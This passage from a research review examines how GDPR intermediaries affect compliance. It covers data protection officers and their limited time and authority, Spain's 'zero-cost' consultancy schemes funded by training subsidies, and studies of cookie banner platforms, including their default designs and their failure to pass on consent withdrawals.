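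Officers can put legal questions into terms that developers understand. In *We Are Not There Yet*, von Davier, Kollnig and colleagues (2023) collected the views of eight privacy professionals in the US, the UK and the EU. One of them, at a small British company, said she would not ask developers about the "legal basis" of their processing, and put such questions into their language instead. Plain language could not help another privacy professional, at a much larger company, who had to avoid taking "a very strong position" against the business model of a major client. Privacy engineers, who do similar work closer to the code, seem to face the same limit. According to a summary in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), earlier interviews found that these engineers turned law into usable technical guidance, but that their employers' priorities often confined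 them to baseline compliance.

These studies show where advice can get lost, but they rely on a few dozen volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

### An experiment with an officer on call

The closest thing to a test of an officer's advice took place in a German laboratory. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, paid 30 professional software developers €315 each to spend up to five hours working on a health app. Three of the tasks raised privacy issues:

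- Delete the data of a user who had asked to leave. A compliant solution also removed or anonymised the data in the backups.
- Build a search function for doctors. A compliant solution did not let doctors look through the records of other doctors' patients.
- Send advertising emails to the app's users. A compliant solution checked first whether they had consented.

The researchers randomly assigned ten developers to each of three groups. The control group received the tasks with no mention of privacy. The second group received the same tasks and an instruction to comply with privacy rules. The third group received the tasks and the instruction, and could also consult a privacy expert, a certified data protection officer, by chat.

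| Group | Fully compliant solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 of 30 | 3% |
| Instruction only | 3 of 29 | 10% |
| Instruction and expert | 7 of 30 | 23% |

The order is what one would expect if advice helps, but the numbers are small. Two of the ten developers in the expert group produced four of its seven compliant solutions, so two unusually careful people could account for much of the difference. Even with easy access to an expert, the developers in that group got more than three quarters of the tasks wrong or didn't finish them.

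Only four of the ten developers used the chat to contact the expert. Those four produced 5 compliant solutions out of a possible 12, while the six who never asked produced 2 out of 18, about the same rate as the group that had no expert. The developers chose whether to ask, and those who did may have cared more about privacy to begin with, so this difference doesn't show that advice works when people ask for it. One who asked whether the backups also needed clearing said afterwards that the answer was "kind of obvious". The random assignment supports only the comparison between whole groups, including the people who ignored the chat.

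Some developers were reluctant to ask the expert for help. One was afraid of asking too much, and another, who used the chat more than anyone, apologised for "bugging" the expert. Ten of the 30 said that privacy problems in the existing app were not theirs to fix. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In interviews after the search task, 28 of the 30 recognised that patient data should not be open to every doctor, but only six had fully built that protection into their code. On the advertising task, none of the 13 developers who produced a working email function checked for consent. Two others built in consent checks but ran out of time to make the emails work.

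That last result shows the difficulty an officer faces in a company with deadlines, where a missing safeguard, unlike a missing feature, may go unnoticed for years. The officer in the laboratory could only answer questions. An officer who reviewed the code before release, and had a manager willing to delay the launch, might have caught many of the mistakes, but Horstmann and colleagues did not test that.

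### Officers, executives and breach records

No published study appears to isolate the effect of data protection officers on breaches, complaints or fines. Researchers have looked for links between other executives and breaches, mostly in the United States. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker examined large and medium-sized listed companies from 2005 to 2013 in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*. Companies were more likely to detect and report a data breach if their chief executive had expertise in information technology, but less likely to report one if their chief financial officer did. A later paper by the same team, *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, extended the period to 2017 and found that chief executives with IT expertise were associated with fewer breaches. Companies with a chief information officer, who runs a company's IT, in the top management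 team also had fewer breaches of every type examined.

The two papers found opposite results for chief executives. Both findings could be right, because the number of reported breaches depends on detection as well as prevention. Selection is also a problem, since companies that include their head of IT in top management may take security more seriously in general. The researchers checked for this kind of bias and say their results held.

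A data protection officer might not prevent breaches even if a chief information officer does, because their powers differ. A chief information officer can choose the systems, set the security budget and order staff to change a setting. A data protection officer advises, and under the X-FAB ruling is not allowed to decide why and how the company processes data. The American studies suggest that expertise near the top of a company matters when the person who has it also has the authority to act on it. They are much weaker evidence that an adviser would have the same effect.

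One study found fewer breaches after the GDPR took effect. According to the University of East Anglia (UEA), it compared companies newly exposed to the law with companies in healthcare, banking and insurance, which already worked under stricter rules. The fall was equivalent to 10 fewer breaches in a year. But the GDPR brought fines, breach reporting, security duties and data protection officers at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

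### Time, management and the threat of a fine

There is no direct measure of officers' effect, so the best evidence is about whether they have the conditions they need to have one. The most basic condition is time. In CNIL's November 2025 survey, 77% of officers worked without a team and 66% had no budget. Among in-house officers, including those shared by several organisations, 85% did the job part-time and 60% spent a quarter of their working hours or less on it. In a 35-hour French week, that is under nine hours to train staff, answer requests, review contracts and follow every new project. The EDPB, relying mostly on employers' answers, reported better conditions.

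CNIL scored each officer's position from 0 to 12 based on working time, budget, team, experience, field of expertise and the size of the organisation, then sorted officers into three groups.

| | Lowest scores (32% of officers) | Middle scores (52%) | Highest scores (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a budget | 4% | 35% | 93% |
| Spend at least 75% of their time on the role | 2% | 23% | 71% |
| Work in an organisation with 1,000 or more staff | 8% | 23% | 69% |
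| Take part in its AI projects | 43% | 58% | 72% |

Officers with more resources took part in more AI projects. But the resource score includes the size of the organisation, and large organisations may have formal approval procedures that involve the officer regardless of budget. Officers can also take part without changing the result. Among officers whose organisations used or planned to use AI, 40% had trouble getting involved early enough, and an officer who arrives after the company has bought the software can influence little.

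Data protection officers' workload is about to grow. The EU's AI Act does not mention them, but 55% of those in organisations that use or plan to use AI said they were already responsible for complying with it. Only 27% felt they knew the act well. Even so, 71% wanted officers to take on checking compliance with it. CNIL's president notes in her preface that other officers object because their existing work leaves little time for another law and they fear neglecting personal data. On CNIL's figures, their worry seems justified for anyone who does the job one day a week.

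More hours will not help officers much if management has already decided the outcome. In noyb's July 2025 survey, 82% of the professionals who worked for controllers said that risk assessments arrived at a predefined outcome. Respondents also said that impact assessments took a lot of work and gave limited protection, whereas they considered security duties extremely useful. An assessment that ends in approval may still have been useful, since the officer may have had the riskiest features removed first. But if the conclusion is fixed in advance, the assessment is paper compliance, however carefully the officer writes it. 80.4% of respondents also described the contracts that controllers must sign with their processors as "paper compliance" or agreed that they were hardly enforceable, and 85% said that the processor often had the market power to dictate the terms. An officer at a small firm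 can object to a clause in a large cloud provider's standard contract, but has no bargaining power.

Noyb's sample leans towards critics, and its respondents were imprecise about their own work, since the hours they reported for individual duties added up to far more than a working week. But an 82% majority is hard to explain by recruitment alone. Even if everyone in that majority were unusually pessimistic, they would still be a large number of officers.

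Data protection professionals say that fines can persuade reluctant managers to comply. *Data Protection Day*, published by noyb, reports that in the January 2024 survey, 67.4% said a decision with a fine against their own company would influence its leaders to comply more, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. A data protection officer cannot fine anyone, but can cite a competitor's fine when the sales department wants to ignore the rules.

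That argument depends on how likely a fine is, and only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in one. Suppose that a company earns €1 million from an unlawful practice and risks a fine of €10 million:

expected fine = probability of a fine × size of the fine = 0.013 × €10 million = €130,000

On these figures the practice is profitable, and it would remain so unless the probability of a fine exceeded 10%. The real probability could be higher or lower than 1.3%. Many cases are minor complaints, so a serious violation may be more likely to draw a fine once an authority takes it up, but most violations never become a case. A public sanction can also damage a company's reputation even when the fine is small, and officers told CNIL that firms whose business depends on data worried most about their reputation with clients and partners.

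The three conditions probably depend on one another. A well-paid officer whom nobody fears or listens to can produce excellent documents without changing what the company does. Even when the company faces a large fine, the officer needs time to find out what the engineers are building. Authorities can influence the threat of fines more easily than they can a company's budget or its managers' attitudes, but they may have to keep renewing that threat, as the rebound in online tracking after Google's 2019 fine suggests.

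## Spain's zero-cost privacy consultancies

A hair salon with three employees has duties under the GDPR because it keeps customers' phone numbers and staff records, but it rarely has a data protection officer. An owner who doesn't know the law may hire a consultancy to handle those duties. In Spain, some consultancies have offered to do this for little or nothing and have covered the price with public money meant for staff training. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, calls these offers "zero cost" and warns in an information sheet (2019) that they can involve fraud.

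### How the scheme works

Spanish employers can recover some of what they spend on staff training by deducting it from their social security contributions. A state foundation called Fundae handles the subsidy. In the abusive version of the scheme:

1. A consultancy approaches a small firm or a self-employed person and plays on the fear of GDPR fines.
2. It offers to bring the business into line with the law for free if the business also buys a training course for an employee.
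3. The business deducts the price of the course from its contributions, so the training subsidy in effect pays for the legal advice.
4. The consultancy hands over forms it has already filled in, without studying how the business uses data.

The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, its decision on a complaint about five firms, shows what such an offer could look like. One of them, Conversia, had about 290 employees, and its clients typically had three or four. In an undated email, a Conversia employee quoted €350 plus VAT for data protection advice alone. A client that booked a €420 course would get the advice as a gift and could deduct the €420. Before VAT, the client would save €350, Conversia would take in €70 more, and the training subsidy would cover the full €420. The advice was not always free. In January 2018, Conversia quoted another small company €1,368 and recommended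 two courses to recover €836, which left the company €532 to pay.

Conversia's representatives confirmed to inspectors that the course could be on any subject, not just data protection. A 2016 email offered a choice of 17 subjects.

A package like this can be legitimate if the employee takes a real course at a fair price and the consultancy does real work. It is abusive when the training is a pretext for claiming the subsidy, or when the advice consists of template documents that don't describe the client's business.

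Concern about the training subsidy went beyond data protection. After an audit of the funds, a parliamentary resolution in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2018), urged the government to show "zero tolerance" of fraud in the training system. It also asked for proper regulations on matters until then covered by internal instructions and notices.

### A complaint from other privacy professionals

On 4 June 2018, ten days after the GDPR began to apply, the Spanish association of privacy professionals, APEP, complained to the AEPD about the five firms. It alleged misleading advertising, prices too low to pay for expert work, and the use of training money for consultancy. APEP's members compete with these firms, so their interest in the complaint was commercial as well as professional. One of the accused firms replied that it was an APEP partner and had accepted the association's code of ethics,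 so a small business could not have used that code to tell the two sides apart.

The AEPD questioned four of the firms in writing and sent inspectors to Conversia's Madrid office. Conversia's sales material listed a "certificate of compliance", which its representatives described as a poster that clients could display but that had no legal effect. One employee wrote in an email that an impact assessment was mandatory under the new law, although only high-risk processing requires one. Conversia's older contracts could be read as requiring every company to have a data protection officer. Conversia said it had drafted them before anyone knew which companies would need one.

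The AEPD closed the case without finding an infringement of data protection law. It had examined how the five firms handled personal data in their own businesses, not the quality of their advice. It still found that one firm's website collected names and email addresses without a visible privacy notice, which the firm fixed only after the investigation had begun. Many of the firms' contracts with their own data processors also fell short of the GDPR, although a transitional rule kept older contracts valid until May 2022 at the latest.

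The AEPD sent its decision to the labour inspectorate, the employment service, Fundae, the tax agency and the competition authority, in case the facts concerned them. The decision therefore neither found fraud nor cleared the firms' advice. It also shows a gap in the GDPR, which requires data protection officers to have expert knowledge but sets no such standard for consultants. A consultancy can give its clients useless documents without breaking data protection law itself, while the clients remain liable for any violation.

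### The 2019 warning

The AEPD wrote its information sheet with the labour inspectorate and the tax agency, and published it on 4 July 2019. Its main objection is that zero-cost services may provide compliance in form but not in substance. The AEPD believes a proper service starts with a detailed study of the client, including its uses of data, computer systems and document management. In the accompanying press release, the AEPD (2019) calls advice based on generic documents insufficient if it ignores the particular business.

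The sheet also lists misleading sales claims. Some consultancies told small firms that every organisation must appoint a data protection officer, or that doing the work themselves would take more effort than they could manage. Some used the AEPD's logo to suggest official backing.

Much of the warning concerns what can happen to the client:

| Problem | Who can impose a penalty | Possible penalty |
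|---|---|---|
| Using training subsidies to pay for advice | Labour inspectorate | €626 to €187,515, possibly for each firm and each course, plus repayment of the subsidy |
| Presenting advice, which carries 21% VAT, as VAT-exempt training | Tax agency | At least 50% of the unpaid tax |
| Failing to comply with the GDPR despite having the documents | AEPD | A GDPR sanction |

The threat to a client depends heavily on the size of the fine. Suppose that a firm saves €350 on advice by booking a sham course, and that if inspectors find out, it must repay a €420 subsidy and pay the lowest fine:

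break-even probability = €350 ÷ (€420 + €626) ≈ 33%

The firm would gain money, on average, unless the chance of detection exceeded one in three. With the highest fine, it would break even at a detection chance of about 0.2%.

By then Spain had also changed its law to deal with the sellers. Its data protection act of December 2018 classes several sales methods as "aggressive practices" under Spain's unfair competition law. They include impersonating the AEPD, appearing to work with it, and using the threat of fines to restrict a customer's freedom to decide. Another, which closely matches the zero-cost scheme, is offering documents with a training course to make a client appear compliant without checking that it is.

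Victims can sue the seller in a commercial court, but a salon owner who paid nothing has little to gain and may not know that the documents are worthless. Competing consultancies have a stronger reason to sue and are better able to judge the documents.

The warning gives no number of cases, so it does not show how common the documented abuse is. Conversia told inspectors that about half of its clients chose the package of training and advice, but this figure covers only one company and does not show how many of those clients received poor work. Researchers could estimate how common poor work is by posing as the same small clinic, buying advice from a random sample of consultancies and asking experts to grade it without knowing who produced it.

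### Why the cheapest documents can win

Data protection advice is often what economists call a "credence good", a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A restaurant owner, for example, probably cannot tell whether a privacy policy fits the business. If nothing goes wrong for five years, the reason may be excellent advice or luck.

An invented example shows how this can drive competent advisers out. Suppose that a proper review is worth €1,000 to a clinic and costs the consultant €700 to carry out, while a set of templates is worth €100 and costs €50. The clinic cannot tell the two apart and thinks half of all consultants do proper work:

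expected value = 0.5 × €1,000 + 0.5 × €100 = €550

A clinic that cannot tell which consultants will deliver a proper review will pay at most €550. Consultants who do proper reviews lose money at that price, so they stop offering them. Once only templates remain, the clinic will pay no more than €100, even though the clinic and the consultant would both have gained from a proper review at, say, €850.

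Many owners may not want a proper review. An owner who only wants to avoid a fine needs documents to show an inspector, and those matter only if an inspector comes. The AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº46* (2026) reports that the agency received more than 30,000 complaints in 2025, 64% more than in 2024. According to the consultancy BDO, 325 cases ended in a fine that year, about one for every 95 complaints. Even firms that report their own data breaches are seldom investigated. The AEPD's *Balance del Marco de Responsabilidad Social 2019-2024* counts more than 11,000 breach notifications between May 2018 and August 2024. The agency passed 278 of them, about 2.5%, to its inspectors.

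Guarantees and reputation can help buyers in such markets. Conversia said it had insurance that would pay clients' fines caused by its own mistakes. Such a guarantee normally signals quality, because bad work would cost the seller money. But the signal is weak where fines are rare, since even a careless seller would seldom have to pay.

Reputation may not reliably identify good consultants either. Conversia found many clients through *gestorías*, the agencies that handle paperwork for small Spanish businesses. A *gestoría* works with many businesses and could in principle learn which consultants are good, but it may be no better than its clients at judging a risk analysis.

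### What good advice adds to free tools

The AEPD does not tell small firms to avoid consultancies, and a good one can do things that an owner can't. It can discover that a clinic's receptionist sends test results from a personal email account, or that a former employee still has a password, and help fix the problem. It can also spread the cost of learning the law over hundreds of clients. These benefits depend on someone having time to look, which external data protection officers with too many clients also lack.

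For simple cases, the AEPD offers free tools that do some of the same work:

| Tool | Purpose | Use by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilita | Produces basic documents for businesses with low-risk data | More than 1.1 million downloads |
| Facilita Emprende | Advises technology start-ups | More than 19,000 downloads |
| Evalúa-Riesgo | Identifies risks and whether an impact assessment is necessary | More than 350,000 uses |
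| Gestiona | Helps small firms analyse risks and carry out impact assessments | More than 81,000 uses |

Facilita consists of three screens of questions. It first checks whether the business is suitable, then produces privacy notices, contract clauses, a record of how the business uses data and a list of minimum security measures. The AEPD condemns consultancies for selling templates, and these documents are templates too, but Facilita is free and screens out businesses with riskier data. A salon that keeps only customer and staff details may need little more, and would gain nothing by paying €350 for similar forms.

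Facilita cannot check whether anyone follows the security measures it lists. *FACILTA EMPRENDE RGPD*, the Galician regional government's page on the start-up version, warns that obtaining the documents is not enough. The download figures therefore show strong demand for free documents, but they don't show that people's data is better protected.

Free personal advice has become harder for small firms to get. The 2019 warning directed them to INFORMA, where businesses could send the AEPD written questions. The AEPD answered more than 5,600 of these in 2019 and 2020. In November 2020, the AEPD replaced INFORMA with a channel for data protection officers, which firms without an officer cannot use. A chatbot has answered simpler questions since April 2023, with the option of help from a member of staff.

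The AEPD has since promised more help for small businesses and the self-employed, including guides and practical tools, in its *Ejes del Plan Estratégico 2025*, an outline of its plan for 2025 to 2030. It published updated answers to common questions in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Agency published updated frequently asked questions on data protection*. The AEPD's *Principales hitos de 2025* describes data protection officers and other privacy professionals as fundamental allies in compliance.

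### The quality of impact assessments and training

Template documents are a problem in more complex work as well. For *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023) held focus groups with 16 privacy professionals in January 2018 and with ten in November 2019, after the GDPR had taken effect. The second group had six consultants, two data protection officers and two academics. They found manuals and templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance and less useful for working out how to protect people.

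One reason is that an impact assessment requires judgements that a form cannot supply. Assessors commonly score a risk by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. Suppose a school is considering software that monitors pupils' mental health, scores the severity of a leak at 4 out of 5, and treats any total above 12 as high risk. If the assessor puts the likelihood at 2, the total is 8 and the project looks acceptable, but a likelihood of 4 raises the total to 16, which counts as high risk. Participants found likelihood harder to estimate than severity. One officer described the process as "making an educated guess", and a consultant called it "finger in the wind". Several participants said they had no training in risk assessment.

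Some participants also said, as Waldman's interviewees had, that companies paid more attention to harm to the business than to harm to individuals. Zarrabi and colleagues cite a Dutch interview study of data protection officers that reached the same conclusion. A thorough assessment of risks to the business can still overlook risks to the people the law is meant to protect.

Staff training had similar weaknesses. "It took me ten minutes; I could just click through," said one officer who worked with schools. The officer suggested that a school could use proof of training to shift the blame for a mistake onto the employee who made it. Some companies also cited staff training as evidence of full compliance.

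Participants did think awareness of data protection had improved. But the study recorded the opinions of a small number of people and did not grade any assessments or training courses. The two groups only partly overlapped, so differences between them may reflect who attended. Most members of the second group were consultants, who benefit if companies believe that templates are not enough.

Outsiders find it hard to check such opinions because the GDPR does not require organisations to publish their impact assessments, though a data protection authority can demand to see them. In 2025 the AEPD fined AENA, which runs Spain's airports, just over €10 million for breaching the impact assessment duty, according to BDO. A fine that size gives a large company a strong incentive to take assessments seriously, but it gives the owner of a small clinic little reason to expect an inspection.

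## Cookie banner suppliers

The evidence on cookie banner suppliers is better than the evidence on data protection officers or consultants, because anyone can load a company's website and inspect its banner, while outsiders can rarely read its impact assessment. Researchers have examined the banners on hundreds of thousands of sites.

Cookies are small files that a website, or a company working with it, stores in a visitor's browser and can read later. Some record what is in a shopping basket, and others let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many sites. A website's owner can build a cookie banner in-house or use a ready-made consent management platform (CMP).

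### From the banner to the advertiser

Two European laws apply to cookies. Since an amendment in 2009, the ePrivacy Directive has required consent for storing or reading information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. An online shop can therefore set a cookie that remembers what is in the basket without asking, but it needs consent for advertising cookies. The GDPR defines what counts as consent. People must give it freely and by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box is not enough, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

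A CMP is involved at every stage:

1. The website's owner signs up with a supplier, chooses the banner's wording, buttons and colours, and adds a short piece of the supplier's code to the site. Many suppliers also scan the site for trackers and sort them by purpose.
2. When a visitor arrives, the code displays the banner. The site should hold back all non-essential cookies until the visitor answers.
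3. The CMP stores the answer in the visitor's browser. Some CMPs use a shared format from the Transparency and Consent Framework, which belongs to IAB Europe, an association of the online advertising industry. In this format, a string of characters lists the purposes the visitor accepted and the companies that may rely on the consent.
4. Advertising companies' code on the page reads the string, or the page sends it to their servers along with other requests.
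5. If the visitor later withdraws consent, the CMP should update the stored answer, and the companies that received the first answer should receive the new one.

A website's owner is the controller and remains liable for how the site behaves, even if a supplier designed the cookie banner, as Toth, Bielova and Roca explain in *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* (2022). Suppliers have traditionally argued that they only provide a tool and that the owner decides how to set it up.

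### The 2020 study

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, was the first well-known test of CMP banners. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The researchers examined 680 banners from five popular CMPs on the 10,000 most visited British websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum requirements: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance.

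In an experiment with 40 people, the same team found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised the share who consented from 55% to 77%. Three other experiments found increases of 13, 19 and 30 percentage points, according to *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025). A missing reject button therefore changes how many people's data advertisers receive.

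### Two recent studies

Nouwens and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in August and September 2024. They tried to load the 10,000 most popular national websites in each of 31 countries, or all that existed in the smallest countries, and loaded 254,148. Two thirds of the sites had a banner, and CMPs supplied at least 67% of those banners. The researchers identified 115 suppliers, but the top three (Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust) had about 37% of the CMP market.

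A banner passed the test if its first screen offered accept and reject options of similar visibility, had no optional purpose ticked in advance, and let visitors choose between purposes or open a settings page. Only 15% passed. The most common failure was having no reject option on the first screen, which was true of 56% of banners. Another 24% had a reject option that was harder to see than the accept option. The real compliance rate is probably lower, because the test did not cover whether sites obeyed visitors' choices.

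The researchers found that the CMP a site used explained 17.8% of the variance in whether sites passed. Whether the national regulator had issued guidance explained 0.8%, and a history of fines had no detectable effect.

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, were more positive about regulators and less positive about suppliers. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the number offering a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) to 760 (30.66%). Across 23 countries, compliance was higher where the authority had handled more cookie cases (r = 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) and where it had published guidance (r = 0.62).

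Dimova and colleagues give most of the credit for the improvement to website owners, who were responding to regulators and public concern, and very little to consent management platforms. One of them works for CNIL, whose enforcement they count among the causes.

| | Nouwens and colleagues | Dimova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August and September 2024 | September 2018 to September 2024 |
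| Banners analysed | 169,901 | 2,479 for the main trend |
| Source | Live websites, visited from Denmark | Archived copies, recorded from the US |
| Test | Three conditions on the first screen | A reject option anywhere in the banner |
| Share that passed in 2024 | 15% | 30.66% |
| Main influence named | The choice of CMP | Website owners and regulators |

### Why they disagree

The different tests explain only part of the gap between 15% and 31%. On reject options alone, Nouwens and colleagues found one on the first screen of 45% of banners, whereas Dimova and colleagues found one anywhere in only 30.66%. The samples also differ. The archive study followed sites that had put up a banner by 2018, and some of those may have kept an old design. Its method also missed about half of all banners. These omissions matter less for the trend, provided the method missed similar kinds of banner each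 year, but they make it unsafe to combine the two studies into a single timeline.

A bigger source of disagreement is the way each team measured the influence of regulators. "0.8% of the variance" sounds like almost nothing, but for a yes-or-no outcome it can go with a large difference between groups. Nouwens and colleagues mark 17 countries whose regulators had issued guidance and imposed fines. Adding up their country figures gives these pass rates:

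- Countries with guidance and fines: 18,864 of 104,930 banners, or 18.0%
- Other countries: 6,925 of 64,971 banners, or 10.7%

The pass rate is more than two thirds higher in the first group. Yet the share of variance that this split explains is tiny:

share explained = p(1 − p) × d² ÷ [m(1 − m)]

Here p is the share of banners in the first group (0.618), d is the difference between the two pass rates (0.073) and m is the overall pass rate (0.152). The result is about 0.01, or 1%. It is small because most banners fail in both groups, so a site's country is a poor predictor of whether its banner passes. Dimova and colleagues compared national averages, which removes the differences between sites within a country and makes the same kind of relationship look strong. The two papers' findings on regulators are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

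The figure for CMPs may also be too high. The regression behind it has about 270,000 observations, which matches the number of sites the researchers targeted, but only 169,901 sites had a banner. If the regression counted sites without a banner as failures, part of the apparent influence of CMPs is the effect of having any banner.

The teams were also answering different questions. Suppose that over six years, sites became 28 percentage points more likely to offer a reject option, regardless of which supplier they used or whether they built their own banner. A site's supplier would still predict whether it has the option today, but would explain none of the improvement. A snapshot like that of Nouwens and colleagues can show how sites differ by supplier, but not whether suppliers explain a change over time.

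The evidence for regulators' influence also has weaknesses. The correlation covers only 23 countries, and the link with enforcement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Countries with active authorities may also have a public that cares more about privacy. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases or guidance, yet 42.74% of its banners offered a reject option in 2024, more than in France. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere affected sites in countries like Slovakia. If so, comparing countries understates the effect of enforcement, because fines in one country changed banners in others.

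### Comparing the suppliers

Both studies found large gaps between suppliers. These are the 2024 figures from Dimova and colleagues, with the difference from in-house banners added:

| Banner | With a reject option | Difference from in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 55.16% | +28.47 points |
| OneTrust | 49.19% | +22.50 points |
| In-house | 26.69% | – |
| Cookies Consent | 13.39% | −13.30 points |

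Owners choose their supplier, so these differences include a selection effect. Replacing an in-house banner with Cookiebot would not necessarily make an owner 28 points more likely to offer a reject option. Cookiebot is a Danish product that many sites pay for, and an owner may buy it because they have already decided to comply. Cookies Consent is a free script whose share of CMP users fell from 53.19% in 2018 to 5.94% in 2024. Many of the sites that still use it may not have been updated for years.

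Customers' location could produce a gap even if the software made no difference. In Denmark about 60% of banners had a reject option in 2024, and in Poland about 20%. Imagine two suppliers whose customers simply follow the national pattern:

- Supplier A has 70% of its customers in Denmark and 30% in Poland: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%
- Supplier B has 10% in Denmark and 90% in Poland: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

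Supplier A appears twice as good, although every customer would have had the same banner with either supplier.

The ranking also depends on the test. Only 17% of banners from Usercentrics, which now owns Cookiebot, passed the stricter test of Nouwens and colleagues, compared with 41% of those from OneTrust. The pass rate for CookieYes, the second most used CMP, was 8%. The online shop platform Shopify had the highest pass rate of the twenty suppliers they list, with its built-in banner passing on 65% of sites.

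Dimova and colleagues' best evidence that website owners drove the improvement is that in-house banners improved too. Hardly any banner had a reject option in 2018, but by 2024 more than a quarter of the in-house ones did. However, the researchers could recognise only 18 CMPs, so some banners they classed as in-house probably came from smaller suppliers. They also argue that if CMPs had pushed for compliance, about 90% of a supplier's customers would have switched at some point, which never happened. This is a demanding test, because a supplier that improved the default settings only for new customers would produce a gradual rise.

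Cookiebot may have improved in response to its home regulator, the Danish authority, which published guidance on banners in 2020. Cookiebot's largest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the wider rise of 2022. The timing would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

### What fines and complaints changed

On 31 December 2021, CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. The fines clearly led both companies to change their banners. Google announced a new one in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU, and Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes outside France.

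Other websites seem to have reacted too. Dimova and colleagues report that 16.08% more French sites were compliant in March 2022, and that a further 21.69% had become compliant by September, though these percentages come from only 81 sites. Compliance had not jumped similarly after CNIL published its cookie recommendation in 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. French banners changed after the authority punished someone, which fits what privacy professionals told noyb about how persuasive fines are.

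The rest of Europe also improved in 2022, so CNIL's decision can explain the whole French rise only if it also explains the improvement elsewhere. A second increase, from December 2023 to September 2024, was slightly larger and has no obvious single cause. Dimova and colleagues mention new EDPB guidelines from late 2023 as a possible cause.

Complaints from noyb were another source of pressure. In May 2021 it wrote to the owners of more than 500 websites that used OneTrust, before filing anything with an authority. By August, according to Dimova and colleagues, 42% of the sites had fixed their problems. Many of those fixes must have been partial, because noyb then filed 422 formal complaints. Among all the OneTrust banners in the study, the share with a reject option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022, by which time noyb had started a second round. Other banners improved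 over the same period, so the complaints probably caused only part of the 14-point rise.

The campaign is still useful evidence about intermediaries because the targeted sites had all installed software from one of the best-known suppliers, yet noyb found violations on them. The same software could produce a better banner once a site's owner had a reason to change the settings.

By contrast, Nouwens and colleagues found no effect of fines, but they warn that this does not prove fines are ineffective. No complete public record of fines exists, and they recorded only whether a country had a history of them, so a small penalty counted the same as CNIL's action against Google.

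### Settings that favour consent

A website owner who never opens the settings gets the supplier's default banner. To study these defaults, Toth and colleagues installed ten services from five consent management platform (CMP) companies on empty websites in 2021 and accepted the default options.

Six of the ten default banners made the accept button more prominent than the reject button. Another, a free version of OneTrust's CookiePro, had no reject button on its first screen. Only one, a different free version of CookiePro, had equal accept and reject buttons on its first screen, and its second screen put "Allow All" at the top and "Reject All" at the bottom.

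The defaults also affected who could receive data. Quantcast's free service listed every company registered in IAB Europe's framework, 751 of them in May 2021, as a potential recipient. A site owner could add Google's list of 641 advertising companies with one click, but had to remove unwanted companies by hand. Several other services, including Cookiebot, listed only companies whose trackers they had found on the site or that the owner had added, so long lists were a commercial choice rather than a technical necessity.

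Toth and colleagues see a conflict of interest behind such designs. A CMP's customers want to avoid fines, but many also earn money from personalised advertising, which depends on visitors' consent. CookiePro advertised that it could "maximize opt-in" and offered to test which of two banners got more consent. Crownpeak, another supplier, described its product as "Made for Marketers" and its competitors' as made for compliance or privacy. A supplier may win customers by getting more visitors to consent than its competitors do, but those customers carry most of the legal risk.

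These tests are five years old, and suppliers may have changed their defaults since. The tests also covered new customers with empty sites, so they do not show how many owners kept the default settings. A supplier could measure this with a service that compares two banners. It could randomly give half its new customers a default with equal buttons and count how many still had equal buttons a year later.

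### After the visitor says no

Even a well-designed banner doesn't protect visitors if the site ignores their choice. In *Johnny Can’t Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues tested what happened when visitors withdrew consent. Between March and June 2024 they visited the 200 most popular websites in the world, of which 158 loaded properly. On each site they accepted cookies where they could, looked for a way to withdraw consent, used it, and recorded which cookies remained.

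Sites with a CMP did better on the part of compliance that visitors can see. Visitors could reach the option to withdraw consent in one step or less on 77% of sites with a detected CMP, compared with 30.5% of other sites. The difference may again reflect which sites choose a CMP, but it is the clearest sign that the software makes a right easier to use.

Of the 120 sites that let visitors withdraw consent within the same interface, 69 (57.5%) still had advertising or analytics cookies in the browser afterwards. On most sites the number of these cookies did not fall. The researchers used software to classify the cookies by purpose, and it may have mislabelled some that the site needed. A leftover cookie also doesn't prove that a company kept using it, though the company could still recognise the browser.

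The researchers then followed the signals on a larger set of sites with CMPs. Among 136 that used IAB Europe's framework and allowed withdrawal, 101 (74.2%) sent the visitor's consent to at least one outside company but did not send it the later withdrawal. On 45 of these 101 sites, none of the companies that received the consent received the withdrawal. Google's advertising domain doubleclick.net was the one that most often received only the consent. Some companies may have learned of the withdrawal through channels between servers, which the researchers could not observe, so the true figure could be lower.

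A visitor to one of these sites sees a working "withdraw" button, and the owner has a record that the visitor used it, but advertisers continue to act on the earlier consent. This is very close to paper compliance. Kancherla and colleagues did not compare leftover cookies on sites with and without a CMP, so their results don't show whether the software reduces or worsens the problem.

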